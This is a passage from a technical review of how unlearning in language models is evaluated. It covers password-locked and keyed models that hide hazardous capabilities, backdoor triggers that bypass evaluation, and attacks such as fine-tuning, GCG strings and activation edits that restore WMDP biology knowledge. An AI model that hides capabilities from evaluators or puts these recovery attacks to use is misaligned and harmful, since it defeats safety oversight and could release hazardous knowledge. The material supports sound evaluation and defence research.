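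| Protected cipher | Published | First successful attack | Work needed to get the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 2002 | 2002, by introducing errors | Not stated |
| DES, improved | 2005 | 2007 | As little as $2^{14}$ steps, about 16,000 |
| AES | 2002 | 2004 | $2^{30}$ steps, about a billion; later $2^{22}$, about 4 million |
| AES, with added disturbances | 2009 | 2012 | $2^{32}$ steps, about 4 billion |

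Without the program, an attacker trying every key of the common 128-bit version of AES would have $2^{128}$ keys to try, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Giving the attacker the key removed nearly all of that protection.

Vendors went on selling such software. According to Bos and colleagues, these vendors usually ignored Kerckhoffs's principle, kept their designs secret and changed them after someone broke them. WhibOx, which organises the public contests in this field, likewise describes companies that rely on home-made designs whose security depends on secret techniques. Bos and colleagues then showed that this secrecy gave little protection. They recorded which data and memory addresses a program used as it ran, and looked for statistical links between those records and guesses about the key. This method automatically extracted the keys from four publicly available programs without any knowledge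 of their designs.

Frequent updates offer some protection. A weak design may be good enough if the vendor replaces the program before an attacker can finish breaking it and the content soon loses its value, as with a live football match. But the publisher of an open-weight model can't force anyone to update, and hazardous knowledge stays useful for much longer.

Attackers may not need the key, because they can copy the entire program to another device and use it there to decrypt whatever they like. Cryptographers call this code lifting. For this reason, *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021) warns that a design secure only against key extraction may offer no security at all. Evaluators of unlearned models could make the same mistake if they show only that nobody can locate a piece of knowledge in the weights. An attacker does not need to locate it if a copy of the model still uses it in its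 answers.

This record is discouraging for any unlearning method that hides a capability, but it is weaker evidence about methods that remove one. A white-box cipher has to contain its key in some form to decrypt anything, whereas a model can write essays and summarise documents without containing knowledge of hazardous biology. Evaluators therefore have a reason to find out whether a method has hidden the capability or removed it, and experiments on the weights are the natural way to try.

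### What obfuscation can and cannot hide

The general form of this problem is program obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but its code reveals as little as possible. In the ideal case, called virtual black-box obfuscation, a person who holds the code learns nothing beyond what they could learn by running it on inputs of their choice. If a developer could do this to a model, a white-box attacker would have no advantage over a black-box one, and output tests would be enough to certify the model.

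Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can do this for all programs. Their proof uses a pair of programs built around two long random strings, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$C(x) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } x = \alpha \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad D(P) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(\alpha) = \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The program $D$ takes another program $P$ as its input and checks, within a time limit, whether $P$ turns $\alpha$ into $\beta$. Suppose someone may have swapped $C$ for a program $Z$ that always returns 0. A person who can only send inputs has almost no chance of noticing, because they would have to guess $\alpha$, and each guess succeeds with probability $2^{-128}$ if the string is 128 bits long. A person who holds the code can give the possibly swapped program to $D$, which returns 1 for $C$ and 0 for $Z$. This works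 however thoroughly the code has been scrambled, because scrambling doesn't change what a program does.

The attacker in this proof doesn't need to understand the code, only to have it in a form that another program can process. Fine-tuning exploits a similar advantage, since a training program takes the weights as input, which no series of prompts can do. This is only an analogy, and the theorem doesn't prove that a developer can never hide a capability in a language model. *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation* (2017) explains that the theorem rules out a general-purpose method of ideal obfuscation by showing that at least one family of programs resists it. *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020) extends the negative result to programs encoded as quantum states. Bos and colleagues point out that nobody had proved impossibility for the particular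 functions that white-box cryptographers want to protect.

Indistinguishability obfuscation is a weaker goal. It requires that if two programs give the same output for every input, an observer cannot tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. A complete lookup table achieves this, because it lists the outputs and keeps no trace of the program that produced them. A language model published as a lookup table would give attackers nothing to fine-tune, and tests on outputs would cover everything the attackers had. But with a vocabulary of 32,000 word fragments, a table of all prompts just ten fragments long would need about $10^{45}$ rows. Weights are far more compact, and they can carry information that never appears in ordinary answers. This is why output tests are insufficient, and the argument does not depend on Kerckhoffs's principle.

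### A model with a password

Suppose a developer trains a model to answer hazardous questions only when the prompt contains a random password of 20 letters and digits, and otherwise to answer as if it lacked the knowledge. There are about $7 \times 10^{35}$ such passwords, and trying them all at a billion guesses a second would take about $2 \times 10^{19}$ years. The developer publishes the weights, the training code and the fact that a password exists. If nobody can bypass the password, this arrangement satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle because only a small key is secret, even though the developer has not removed the capability from the model.

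Testing the outputs would not reveal this. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a system that fails one time in a billion, and far fewer than one in a billion random prompts would contain this password.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it performs well on a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt, one that doesn't itself supply the ability, makes it perform well on them. A password contains no knowledge of biology, so the locked model possesses the capability without exhibiting it. This definition also makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because there may always be an untried prompt that would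 elicit it.

They built such models for tasks including programming and mathematics, training each to imitate a much weaker model when the password was absent. Fine-tuning on a few good examples without the password often restored the full ability, though multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. *Locket* (2025), a scheme for charging customers to unlock features of a hosted model, therefore assumes that an attacker can only send prompts.

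Fabien Roger, a co-author of the password study, has considered a password-locked model that fine-tuning could not unlock. A relearning test, which briefly fine-tunes an unlearned model and measures how much of the capability returns, would indicate that this model's knowledge was gone, even though anyone with the password could still retrieve it. If developers then used the same technique without a password, and nobody managed to recover the knowledge, Roger would still fear that it was there. He expects the problem not to arise, because he thinks it is hopeless to make a model resist fine-tuning by an attacker with full access and decent resources. He thinks relearning tests are informative because nobody is good at hiding knowledge from them.

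That condition now looks less certain to hold. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that have published weights and a secret key for rearranging about 5% of those weights. A model has only its public abilities when its weights are in the published order, and it gains others when the key is applied. The team taught the keyed version of a small model 400 invented biographies. That version recalled all of them, while the public version recalled none.

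They then attacked the public version by fine-tuning it on half the biographies. It learned that half perfectly and recalled none of the rest, even after 100 passes through the data. A model that had never seen any of the biographies gave the same result. A relearning test with a proper reference model therefore showed no difference between a file that contained every fact and one that contained none. Recall also stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the key.

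El Feghali and colleagues tested only two models, with 180 million and 650 million weights, and tried just three kinds of attack, none of which combined a study of the activations with a search for the key. A simple detector could partly identify the rearranged components, which might help a more determined attacker. The team offers no cryptographic proof that the lock is secure. Rearranging the weights of a finished model also destroys the model, so a developer has to build the lock in from the start of training and could not have added it to Zephyr-7B along with RMU. Even so, the experiment shows that knowledge can survive in published weights and go undetected by a sensible relearning test.

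The lock does worse on Kerckhoffs's third requirement, that correspondents can change the key at will, and on the similar condition in Carlini and colleagues. The key fits one fixed set of weights, so if an authorised user leaks it, it unlocks every downloaded copy. The leaked key still unlocks those copies after a new release with a new key.

El Feghali and colleagues intend their lock for honest use, but a dishonest developer could use one to deceive an evaluator. In *Forgetting to Forget*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used RMU to produce a model that scored 31.6% on WMDP biology in ordinary testing and 58.1% when a hidden trigger was present. Inspecting the weights may not help. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient inspection can detect keyed behaviour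 in some simpler models. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working version of such a backdoor.

### What the principle establishes for certificates

Kerckhoffs's principle fixes what the evaluator should assume the attacker knows. The developer should give the evaluator the unlearning method, its settings and a description of the forget set, and the evaluator should design attacks with that knowledge. This applies to hosted and open-weight models alike. Together with the two conditions for an acceptable secret, it also determines which secrets a certificate may rely on:

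| Secret | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The unlearning method and its settings | No | No |
| The contents of the forget set | No, as attackers can often find similar documents | No, for the same reason |
| The random direction used by RMU | Possibly, as the developer can rerun RMU with a new one | No, as attackers can estimate it |
| A key that stays on the developer's server | Yes, if the developer can change it and users can't extract it | Not applicable |
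| A password or rearrangement that restores the capability | Only as a declared lock with a replaceable key | No, as nobody can change it in existing copies |

The password case also shows a gap in the usual certificate, which states that a capability stays below a threshold for a given attacker. That statement can be true of a locked model as long as the attacker doesn't have the key. Developers should therefore have to declare whether they know of any input, key or rearrangement that brings the capability back. If they do, the document certifies access control, and its title should say so. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) describes a key-based lock for models and calls its method "access control, not cryptographic secrecy of content". A developer's false denial of having a key may well go undetected by the evaluator, so a certificate of removal also depends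 on evidence about how the developer made the file.

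## Hidden or removed: what tests on the weights have found

Since 2024, researchers have tested unlearned language models by altering their weights or activations and measuring how much of the targeted capability returns. Most of it usually does. Some models have resisted these attempts to recover it, but several of those had also lost much of their general ability.

### An edit to the last layer

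The clearest example of a model passing output tests while keeping what it knew comes from an image classifier. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 network to sort small photographs into ten classes. To make it forget one class, they froze everything except the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score for each class, and retrained that layer to behave as if the class didn't exist. This took 6.2 seconds, and afterwards the model misclassified every picture in the forget set.

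On the usual output metrics, this edit performed comparably to five published methods that took roughly 30 to 60 times as long. It ranked first on a test of whether an attacker can tell which pictures were in the training data, and second on how closely its outputs matched those of a reference model. But the edit left every layer before the last unchanged.

Jeon and colleagues then tested whether models still held features of the forgotten class after published unlearning methods had been applied. They replaced each model's last layer and trained only the new layer on a random 2% of the original data. The reference model, which had never seen the forgotten class, reached at most 41% accuracy on it, while models from at least three unlearning methods exceeded 82%. The reference model could learn the class only during this test, so much of the other models' accuracy must have come from features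 they had kept.

Language models are far larger and have no fixed list of classes, so these percentages don't apply to RMU or WMDP. Researchers had to test those by attacking the language models themselves.

### How RMU came undone

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, attacked the public copy of Zephyr-7B that had been trained with RMU. For comparison, they trained two more versions of the model. One used negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that makes hazardous answers less likely than they were in the original model. The other used DPO, a common way of training a model to refuse. They counted unlearning as a failure if anyone could restore substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by fine-tuning on data with little or no information about the hazardous subject.

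The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology. The three edited versions scored as follows:

| WMDP biology accuracy (%) | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers off the inner layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Placing an optimised text before each question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
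| Removing certain directions from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples (best result) | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

Fine-tuning on just ten retain-set examples, none of which covered the hazardous topics, restored almost everything RMU had taken away and lowered the MMLU score by less than two points. With 1,000 examples, all three versions recovered fully. Such data is unlikely to have taught the model the answers. Removing directions from the activations provides even stronger evidence because it changes no weights and supplies no new text, so any knowledge it released was already in the weights.

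RMU looked the cleanest of the three methods when judged by its inner layers, at 31.8%, but it was also the easiest to undo. An auditor who could inspect the model but not modify it would therefore have reached the wrong conclusion.

Li and colleagues had reported that GCG, a standard algorithm that uses a model's gradients to search for a string of text that breaks its safeguards, failed against RMU. Łucki and colleagues found that RMU's noise was disrupting the search. They adapted the algorithm to look for text that stops the model from recognising hazardous text, and accuracy rose to 53.9%. An attacker needs the weights to find such a string, but anyone can then paste it into a prompt. A higher score didn't always mean a more useful assistant, because with some of the best strings the model picked the right multiple-choice answer but still couldn't hold a conversation.

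NPO held up better than RMU under most of these attacks, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score more, from 58.1% to 52.1%.

### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions from each training run. Adding one publicly released model brought the total to 65. They attacked each model in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, two disturbed the model's internal activity, and four changed the weights by deleting some of them or by fine-tuning. Each attack had to work for all questions at once, so that it couldn't succeed by just forcing the right answer letter on a particular question.

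They also wanted to give no credit for wrecking a model, so they scored each method by

$$S = \frac{(\text{drop in WMDP biology}) - (\text{drop in general ability})}{(\text{original WMDP biology}) - (\text{chance})}.$$

A perfect method scores 1 and the untouched model scores 0. General ability is a weighted average, with half the weight on MT-Bench, a test with long written answers that show whether a model is still fluent. RMU cut the WMDP biology score by 44 points and general ability by 6, so it scored (44 − 6)/45, or 0.84. TAR, which was designed to resist tampering, cut the same two measures by 42 and 38 points and scored 0.09.

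The table gives the best version from six of the eight methods:

| Method | WMDP biology (%) | After best prompt attack | After best attack on activations or weights | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 | 0 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 | 0.78 |
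| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 | 0.09 |

Representation rerouting had the best score of all. Five different prompt attacks raised the model's WMDP accuracy by no more than two points, but changing the model itself restored 40 points. An evaluator who used only those prompt attacks would have had good grounds to certify the model and would have been badly misled.

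None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, yet they restored more than 30 points for every method that had kept the model useful. A single step restored over 25 points for six of the eight methods. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised TAR's score by more than ten points. But the TAR model scored 1.2 on MT-Bench, which means it can barely write, so Che and colleagues call its resistance unremarkable.

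### Predicting prompt attacks from the weights

Che and colleagues also asked whether an evaluator can use attacks on the weights to learn about prompt attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which matters even for hosted models. Since no one can test unknown attacks, they used their five prompt attacks as stand-ins and checked how well results from the weight attacks predicted results from those five.

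The better of two strong fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. For a stricter check, the UK AI Security Institute ran a private attack whose details most of the team did not know. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models. Strong fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate, with known exceptions, of how much a clever prompt might extract.

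Milder attacks were better at showing which models were more vulnerable. Disturbing the model's internal activity, deleting weights, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text all succeeded most on the models where prompt attacks did. Their success correlated less strongly with that of the Institute's attack, and clearly only for deleting weights and Wikipedia fine-tuning. When the team used four attacks to predict the success of the worst prompt attack, allowing weight and activation attacks among the four raised the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83. This modest gain fits the team's finding that three underlying patterns account for 89% of the variation in attack success, which suggests that many attacks exploit related weaknesses.

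All 65 models descend from one original, and most are snapshots from the same eight training runs. Because they are not independent cases, the team did not treat its correlations as formal statistical tests. In a parallel experiment on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to be more effective than prompt attacks, but the sample was too small to establish a reliable correlation. The 64-in-65 figure may not hold for a much larger model or a new unlearning method.

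### Removing a harmless skill

More recently, Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested whether unlearning can meet the demands of an open release. They looked for an edit that a developer could make after an evaluation had flagged a dangerous capability. The edit had to remove the capability, withstand an attacker with full write access, and leave neighbouring skills intact. Instead of hazardous material, they used geography, invented facts about film directors, and the programming language Perl as harmless proxies. None of the methods they tried met all three requirements.

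Their geography experiments show that output tests can also fail when they are not varied enough. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse certain questions, and both refused all 159 when asked directly. They then had a much smaller model propose answers, asked the larger one whether each was correct, and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". When the right answer was among the candidates, the refusing models picked it 90.8% of the time, against 96.2% for the original model. This attack needs output probabilities but no access to the weights. It would not have helped a real attacker much, though, because over all 159 facts it was right 83.7% of the time, slightly less often than the small model's own majority answer.

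RMU gave a similar result. After the deepest edits, the model ranked the true answer as the most likely completion of a sentence 47% to 60% of the time, but yes-or-no questions still revealed the true answer every time. All 24 versions of RMU tested on geography also damaged other abilities more than the researchers had allowed for.

With Perl, they could check whether the model's programs worked. They gave the edited model 33 problems, ran its code four times on each, and tested for side effects on Python and Bash, two similar languages. When they applied RMU to all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems solved fell slowly from 94% at first, then dropped from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. A drop this fast makes it hard for a developer to stop at the right moment. In five further runs, they tried to stop automatically once the model had lost its ability to write Perl, but in three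 of them its Bash ability had already been damaged too much. When they added Bash to the retain set and repeated the experiment, all five runs damaged Bash before they removed Perl.

Editing a single layer was gentler. Performance on Perl declined smoothly, and in all five runs the researchers found a stopping point within their limits on damage. They then attacked those five models, and each regained at least half of its lost performance after training on eight examples. The gentle and drastic edits differed in the strength and location of the changes as well as in the number of layers. None of these runs produced an edit that was both selective and durable.

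The models in these experiments ranged from 67 million to 8 billion weights. Writing Perl and recalling film directors may also differ from the long chains of steps in a real weapons project. Proud and Fram acknowledge both limits and describe several of their results as exploratory.

### Changes that disappear in rounding

Proud and Fram found a further problem that affects which file an evaluator should test. During training, a computer usually stores each weight with 32 bits. To save memory, developers often release the model in a 16-bit format, bf16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. If unlearning has moved a weight by less than half the gap between neighbouring bf16 values, rounding moves it back to where it started. For an original weight $w_0$, a change $\Delta w$ away from zero vanishes if

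$$|\Delta w| < 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w_0| \rfloor - 8}.$$

Near a weight of about 0.0123, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.000061 apart, so rounding to bf16 erases any change smaller than about 0.00003, or a quarter of one per cent of the weight. Unlearning that spreads many tiny changes over a model is the most vulnerable to this loss.

In early Perl runs with two gentle unlearning methods, Proud and Fram measured 2.3 to 7.2 times less forgetting in the saved 16-bit copies than in the 32-bit originals. A developer who tested the 32-bit model during training and published the 16-bit copy would therefore have released a less thoroughly unlearned model than the one that passed. A broader follow-up was inconclusive, so it isn't clear how common this is.

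Rounding can also erase most of an attack's effect. The gentlest relearning attack tested, which used eight examples, lost 82% of its gain when the resulting model ran in 16 bits. More forceful attacks kept nearly all of their gains, so rounding gives no protection against an attacker who uses one. An evaluator who tried only gentle attacks and tested the rounded model could easily mistake the lost gain for robust unlearning.

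Counting the weights that changed cannot replace testing behaviour. In another experiment, on models trained to refuse harmful requests, rounding erased 37% to 41% of the individual weight changes an attack had made, but the attack worked about as well as before.

Earlier work found that coarser rounding could bring back some kinds of unlearned knowledge, but Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found that it recovered little of the invented personal data they had tried to remove. Either way, the evaluator should test the file after rounding.

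### Audits that only read

Hu and colleagues also show that an auditor can learn a lot without changing any weights. They taught a model the details of 400 fictitious people, including postcodes, and then used several methods to remove some of them. One method makes the correct answer as unlikely as possible. The resulting model produced nonsense when asked for a forgotten postcode. But when the auditors chose the letter or digit with the lowest probability at each step, they recovered about 97% of the forgotten postcodes. Anyone who knew how the method worked could find the right answers this way, because it had made them the least likely. The same procedure did no better than chance on a reference model.

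The postcode test covered only five people, so the exact percentage means little, but the comparison with a reference model is sound. An auditor who looked for the most likely characters would have found nothing, which shows why an evaluator should know the unlearning method.

A clean reading is much less informative. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, designed an unlearning method called LOCUS that tries to find the parts of a model responsible for a capability and edit only those. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the answers to WMDP biology questions from the activations of Qwen3-8B. It was right more than 76% of the time on the original and about 31.5% after LOCUS, not far above chance. Two older approaches left the figure at 67% or 68%. By this measure LOCUS had erased the knowledge. Das and Roy then fine-tuned each model on 100 examples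 from the hazardous domain:

| WMDP biology accuracy of Qwen3-8B (%) | Start | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (an older method) | 38.9 | 52.4 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| LOCUS | 37.8 | 40.1 | 44.5 | 51.2 | 58.4 |

The original model scored 64.8%. After 100 steps, the model treated with gradient ascent had recovered nearly all of the accuracy it had lost, and the model treated with LOCUS had recovered about three quarters. The LOCUS model needed more than 50 steps to reach the accuracy that the gradient ascent model reached in ten. Das and Roy therefore claim that their method delays recovery, but not that it deletes anything permanently. The experiment had no reference model, so some of the rise in accuracy may have been new learning from the 100 examples.

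Other ways of inspecting a model have similar limits. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measure how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight, before and after unlearning. In tests on 12 methods, they found that similar forgetting scores can come from very different internal changes. When they applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B, the sensitivities shifted by 7.0% on hazardous text and by 6.0% on closely related text whose content the model was supposed to retain. They warn that a large shift shows that the model has changed but does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

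Inspection may be more useful for estimating how long an attack would take. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) describes an internal measure of how accessible the forgotten knowledge remains before any attack. Models that scored higher needed far fewer fine-tuning steps to recover the knowledge (rank correlation −0.70), but the score's correlation with how much they recovered was only 0.35. The measure can help an evaluator decide which models to attack first, but it can't replace the attack.

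### When a conversation beats the weights

A conversational attack can sometimes beat a white-box one. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027) compared the adapted GCG attack of Łucki and colleagues, which needs the weights, with two attacks that need only a conversation. GCG usually won by a wide margin. On one version of Llama-3-8B, it raised WMDP biology accuracy from 27% to 62%, while neither conversational attack raised it at all. But on a copy of Zephyr-7B treated with ELM, GCG raised accuracy from 26.6% to 49.3%, while Crescendo, a conversational attack that works over several turns, reached 54.1%.

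This means that GCG was not the best attack available to someone with the weights, according to Carlini and colleagues' rule for checking attacks. An evaluator testing against a white-box attacker should therefore also run the prompt attacks and report the highest score from any of the attacks.

The same experiments include two models that output tests could not distinguish. On Llama-3-8B, RMU and a method called simNPO left WMDP biology accuracy at 25% and 26%. Under attack, the RMU model rose to 28% and the simNPO model to 60%. But RMU also lowered the model's MMLU score from 60% to 40% and its accuracy on 100 safe but advanced biology questions from 100% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The simNPO model had lost about as much, and the attack still worked on it, so damage can't be the whole explanation for RMU's resistance. Perhaps RMU removed more of the knowledge, or perhaps its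 noise disrupted the search again.

The search may be unreliable. Diamant and colleagues and Łucki and colleagues attacked the same public file, Zephyr-7B after RMU, using nominally the same adapted version of GCG. Łucki and colleagues reached 53.9% on WMDP biology, while Diamant and colleagues reached 36.4%. If certification required a score below 40%, the file would have failed on the first result and passed on the second.

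### What a pass is worth

One successful attack within the stated budget refutes a claim of removal, provided the attack did not itself teach the model the answers. The claim can still be false if an attack fails, because a different attack, or the same one carried out differently, might work.

LUNAR, a recent example, retrains a single weight matrix so that the model responds to questions about the forget set by saying it doesn't know. The LUNAR paper reports that the method withstood several white-box attacks. An independent tester then applied it to Llama-2-7B, using invented legal contracts as the forget set. The model gave the right answer about 5% of the time when asked once, but at least one of 16 attempts was right about 30% of the time. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the single-attempt figure to 60%, and reversing LUNAR's redirection without access to the original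 model raised it to 45%. The training relied on a scorer that already had the right answers, which a real attacker might not have, but the original evaluation had plainly included too few attacks.

A model that resists one attack may not resist another. Proud and Fram trained three models to keep refusing even when someone deletes the internal direction associated with refusal. Under that attack, the models still refused at least 89% of the time. Fine-tuning broke all three by the first checkpoint, after eight steps.

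An unsuccessful attack is more informative if the evaluator has shown that the attack can succeed. Proud and Fram declined to attack one of their edited models because their attack had failed to restore even half of what RMU had removed from a comparable model, so another failure would have meant nothing. They also tested PISCES, a method that edits the internal features linked to a concept, and found that it resisted recovery better than RMU did. But when they applied the same kind of edit to randomly chosen features, several of those models also resisted recovery, so they could not attribute the result to finding the right features.

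A certificate based on failed attacks should therefore list them, state the effort spent on each, and show that the same attacks succeeded against a comparable model. It also needs the limits on permitted damage, because without them a model like the one TAR produced would pass.

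## Recovered or newly taught: when a weight-level test misleads

An attacker who can change a model's weights can recover knowledge that unlearning hid, but can also teach the model something it never knew. If an attacker fine-tuned a model on the WMDP biology questions and their answers, the model would score highly on those questions whether or not the developer had removed the knowledge first. A high score after an attack therefore doesn't by itself prove that removal failed, because the knowledge may have come from the attack rather than the model.

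### Input vectors that produce any text

A language model turns each word fragment of a prompt into a vector. Someone who holds the weights can instead feed in their own vectors, called soft tokens, which need not correspond to any word. In a soft token attack, an algorithm adjusts these vectors until the model outputs a chosen text. Some researchers extracted supposedly unlearned text this way and concluded that unlearning had failed.

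Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, checked that inference on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. They fine-tuned copies of two models on TOFU and applied seven unlearning methods to them. They then counted how many soft tokens it took, on average, to make each model produce the right answer:

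| Soft tokens needed | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never fine-tuned on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Fine-tuned on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Fine-tuned, then unlearned (range over seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

No two versions of a model differed significantly, though the counts varied so much between prompts that the experiment could have missed a small difference. Even so, if an attack works about as easily on a model that never saw the text, an auditor can't use it to determine whether another model has forgotten that text.

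The team also made models output strings of random characters, which no training set would contain. One soft token was enough for 150 characters, and ten for more than 400. A random string of 150 characters drawn from 94 symbols carries about 980 bits. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) calculates that a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers could in theory hold 32,768 bits. In these cases the vectors carry the text and the model only decodes it.

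The auditor must already have the target text to run this attack, because the algorithm searches for a way to make the model produce it. A real attacker who had the text would not need the model, although Chen and colleagues suspect that knowing part of the text might be enough to extract the rest. The attack also leaves the weights unchanged, so evaluators can't avoid the problem by ruling out write access alone.

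### Gains on questions about invented people

A fine-tuning attack can teach a model to do better on a test even when the fine-tuning data doesn't contain the answers. For *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), Feng, Xu and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on a few hundred of them. The model then did significantly better on questions they had held back, although it could not have known about any of these people before the fine-tuning.

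Phi-1.5 scored well above 25% before the fine-tuning, so the questions probably contain clues, such as wrong options that sound less plausible. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to use these clues. There are also ten questions about each author, so if questions about the same author appear in both the fine-tuning and test sets, the model can learn facts from the first that help it answer the second. Either way, the model had no knowledge of these authors to recover.

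The result of an attack also depends on how the evaluator reads the model's answer. Feng and colleagues repeated the adapted GCG attack, which places an optimised string before every question, on Zephyr-7B after RMU. They scored the model once by its most probable answer letter and once by the answer it wrote out:

| WMDP biology accuracy (%) | Original | After RMU | After RMU, with the attack string |
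|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable letter | 64.4 | 29.9 | 53.9 |
| Written answer | 59.7 | 10.6 | 26.3 |

The string restored about 70% of the lost accuracy by the first measure and 32% by the second. Feng and colleagues conclude that such attacks may overstate a model's knowledge. But the string raised the written score to about two and a half times its previous level, so the second measure doesn't show that RMU removed the knowledge.

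Similarly, fine-tuning attacks restored the original accuracy when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but not when it was measured by comparing the probabilities of the answer texts. The shortfall was largest for models unlearned with NPO. Relearning also tended to need fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data. An evaluator who tries only one format could therefore miss knowledge that another format would reveal.

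### Could the attack string contain the answers?

Feng and colleagues also asked whether the attack string might be supplying the answers itself. It is 100 word fragments long, and each fragment comes from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so the string can carry

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}.$$

By their count, encoding the right answers to 55% of the roughly 1,300 four-option questions in WMDP biology takes

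$$1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}.$$

The string is therefore large enough to contain the answers, and they argue that this makes it unclear whether the string reactivated old knowledge or introduced new knowledge.

Their count leaves out guessing, which gets a quarter of the answers right. If the string encoded 520 answers and the model guessed the other 780, it would get about 520 + 195 = 715 right, or 55%. Encoding those 520 answers takes only 1,040 bits, so the string has even more spare room than they calculated.

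But having room for the answers doesn't mean that the string contains them. The algorithm that wrote it worked from fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits. The answers to well over a thousand other questions could only have come from a model it was using. It used the original model as well as the unlearned one, steering the unlearned model's activations towards the original's. A careful evaluator would therefore check that the attack also works without the original.

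A few examples can still raise a score a lot. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?", and that one example may be enough to show which kind is wanted. Examples can also teach the format of an answer. In both cases they help the model use what it has already learned, without supplying the answer to an unrelated question about biology.

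To support their argument, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on the WMDP biology test until it had overfitted to the questions. They then used seven of the questions to optimise an attack string on that model. Putting the string before the questions raised the accuracy of an ordinary copy of the model from 39.9% to 53.8%.

This may show that a string can extract answers that a model has memorised. But if a string extracts answers from an unlearned model in the same way, the attack has recovered knowledge the model still held. The experiment also lacks a control, since a string optimised on the ordinary copy might have raised that copy's score just as much by helping it use what it knew. The objection that an attack taught the model the answers is therefore strong against attacks that aim at a known text or train on questions that share clues with the test, but much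 weaker against an attack built from a handful of unrelated examples.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that prevents teaching through the choice of data:

1. Collect facts that the model should lose and that nobody could work out from one another. For example, knowing when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain doesn't help anyone date the release of Pac-Man.
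2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Split the facts at random into a training part, $T$, and a held-out part, $V$.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on $T$, trying several learning rates and keeping the best result.
5. Measure its accuracy on $V$.

Training on $T$ should make the model try to answer such questions again, but it gives the model no information about $V$. If accuracy on $V$ returns, the facts were still in the weights.

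Their definition of removal is strict. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0,$$

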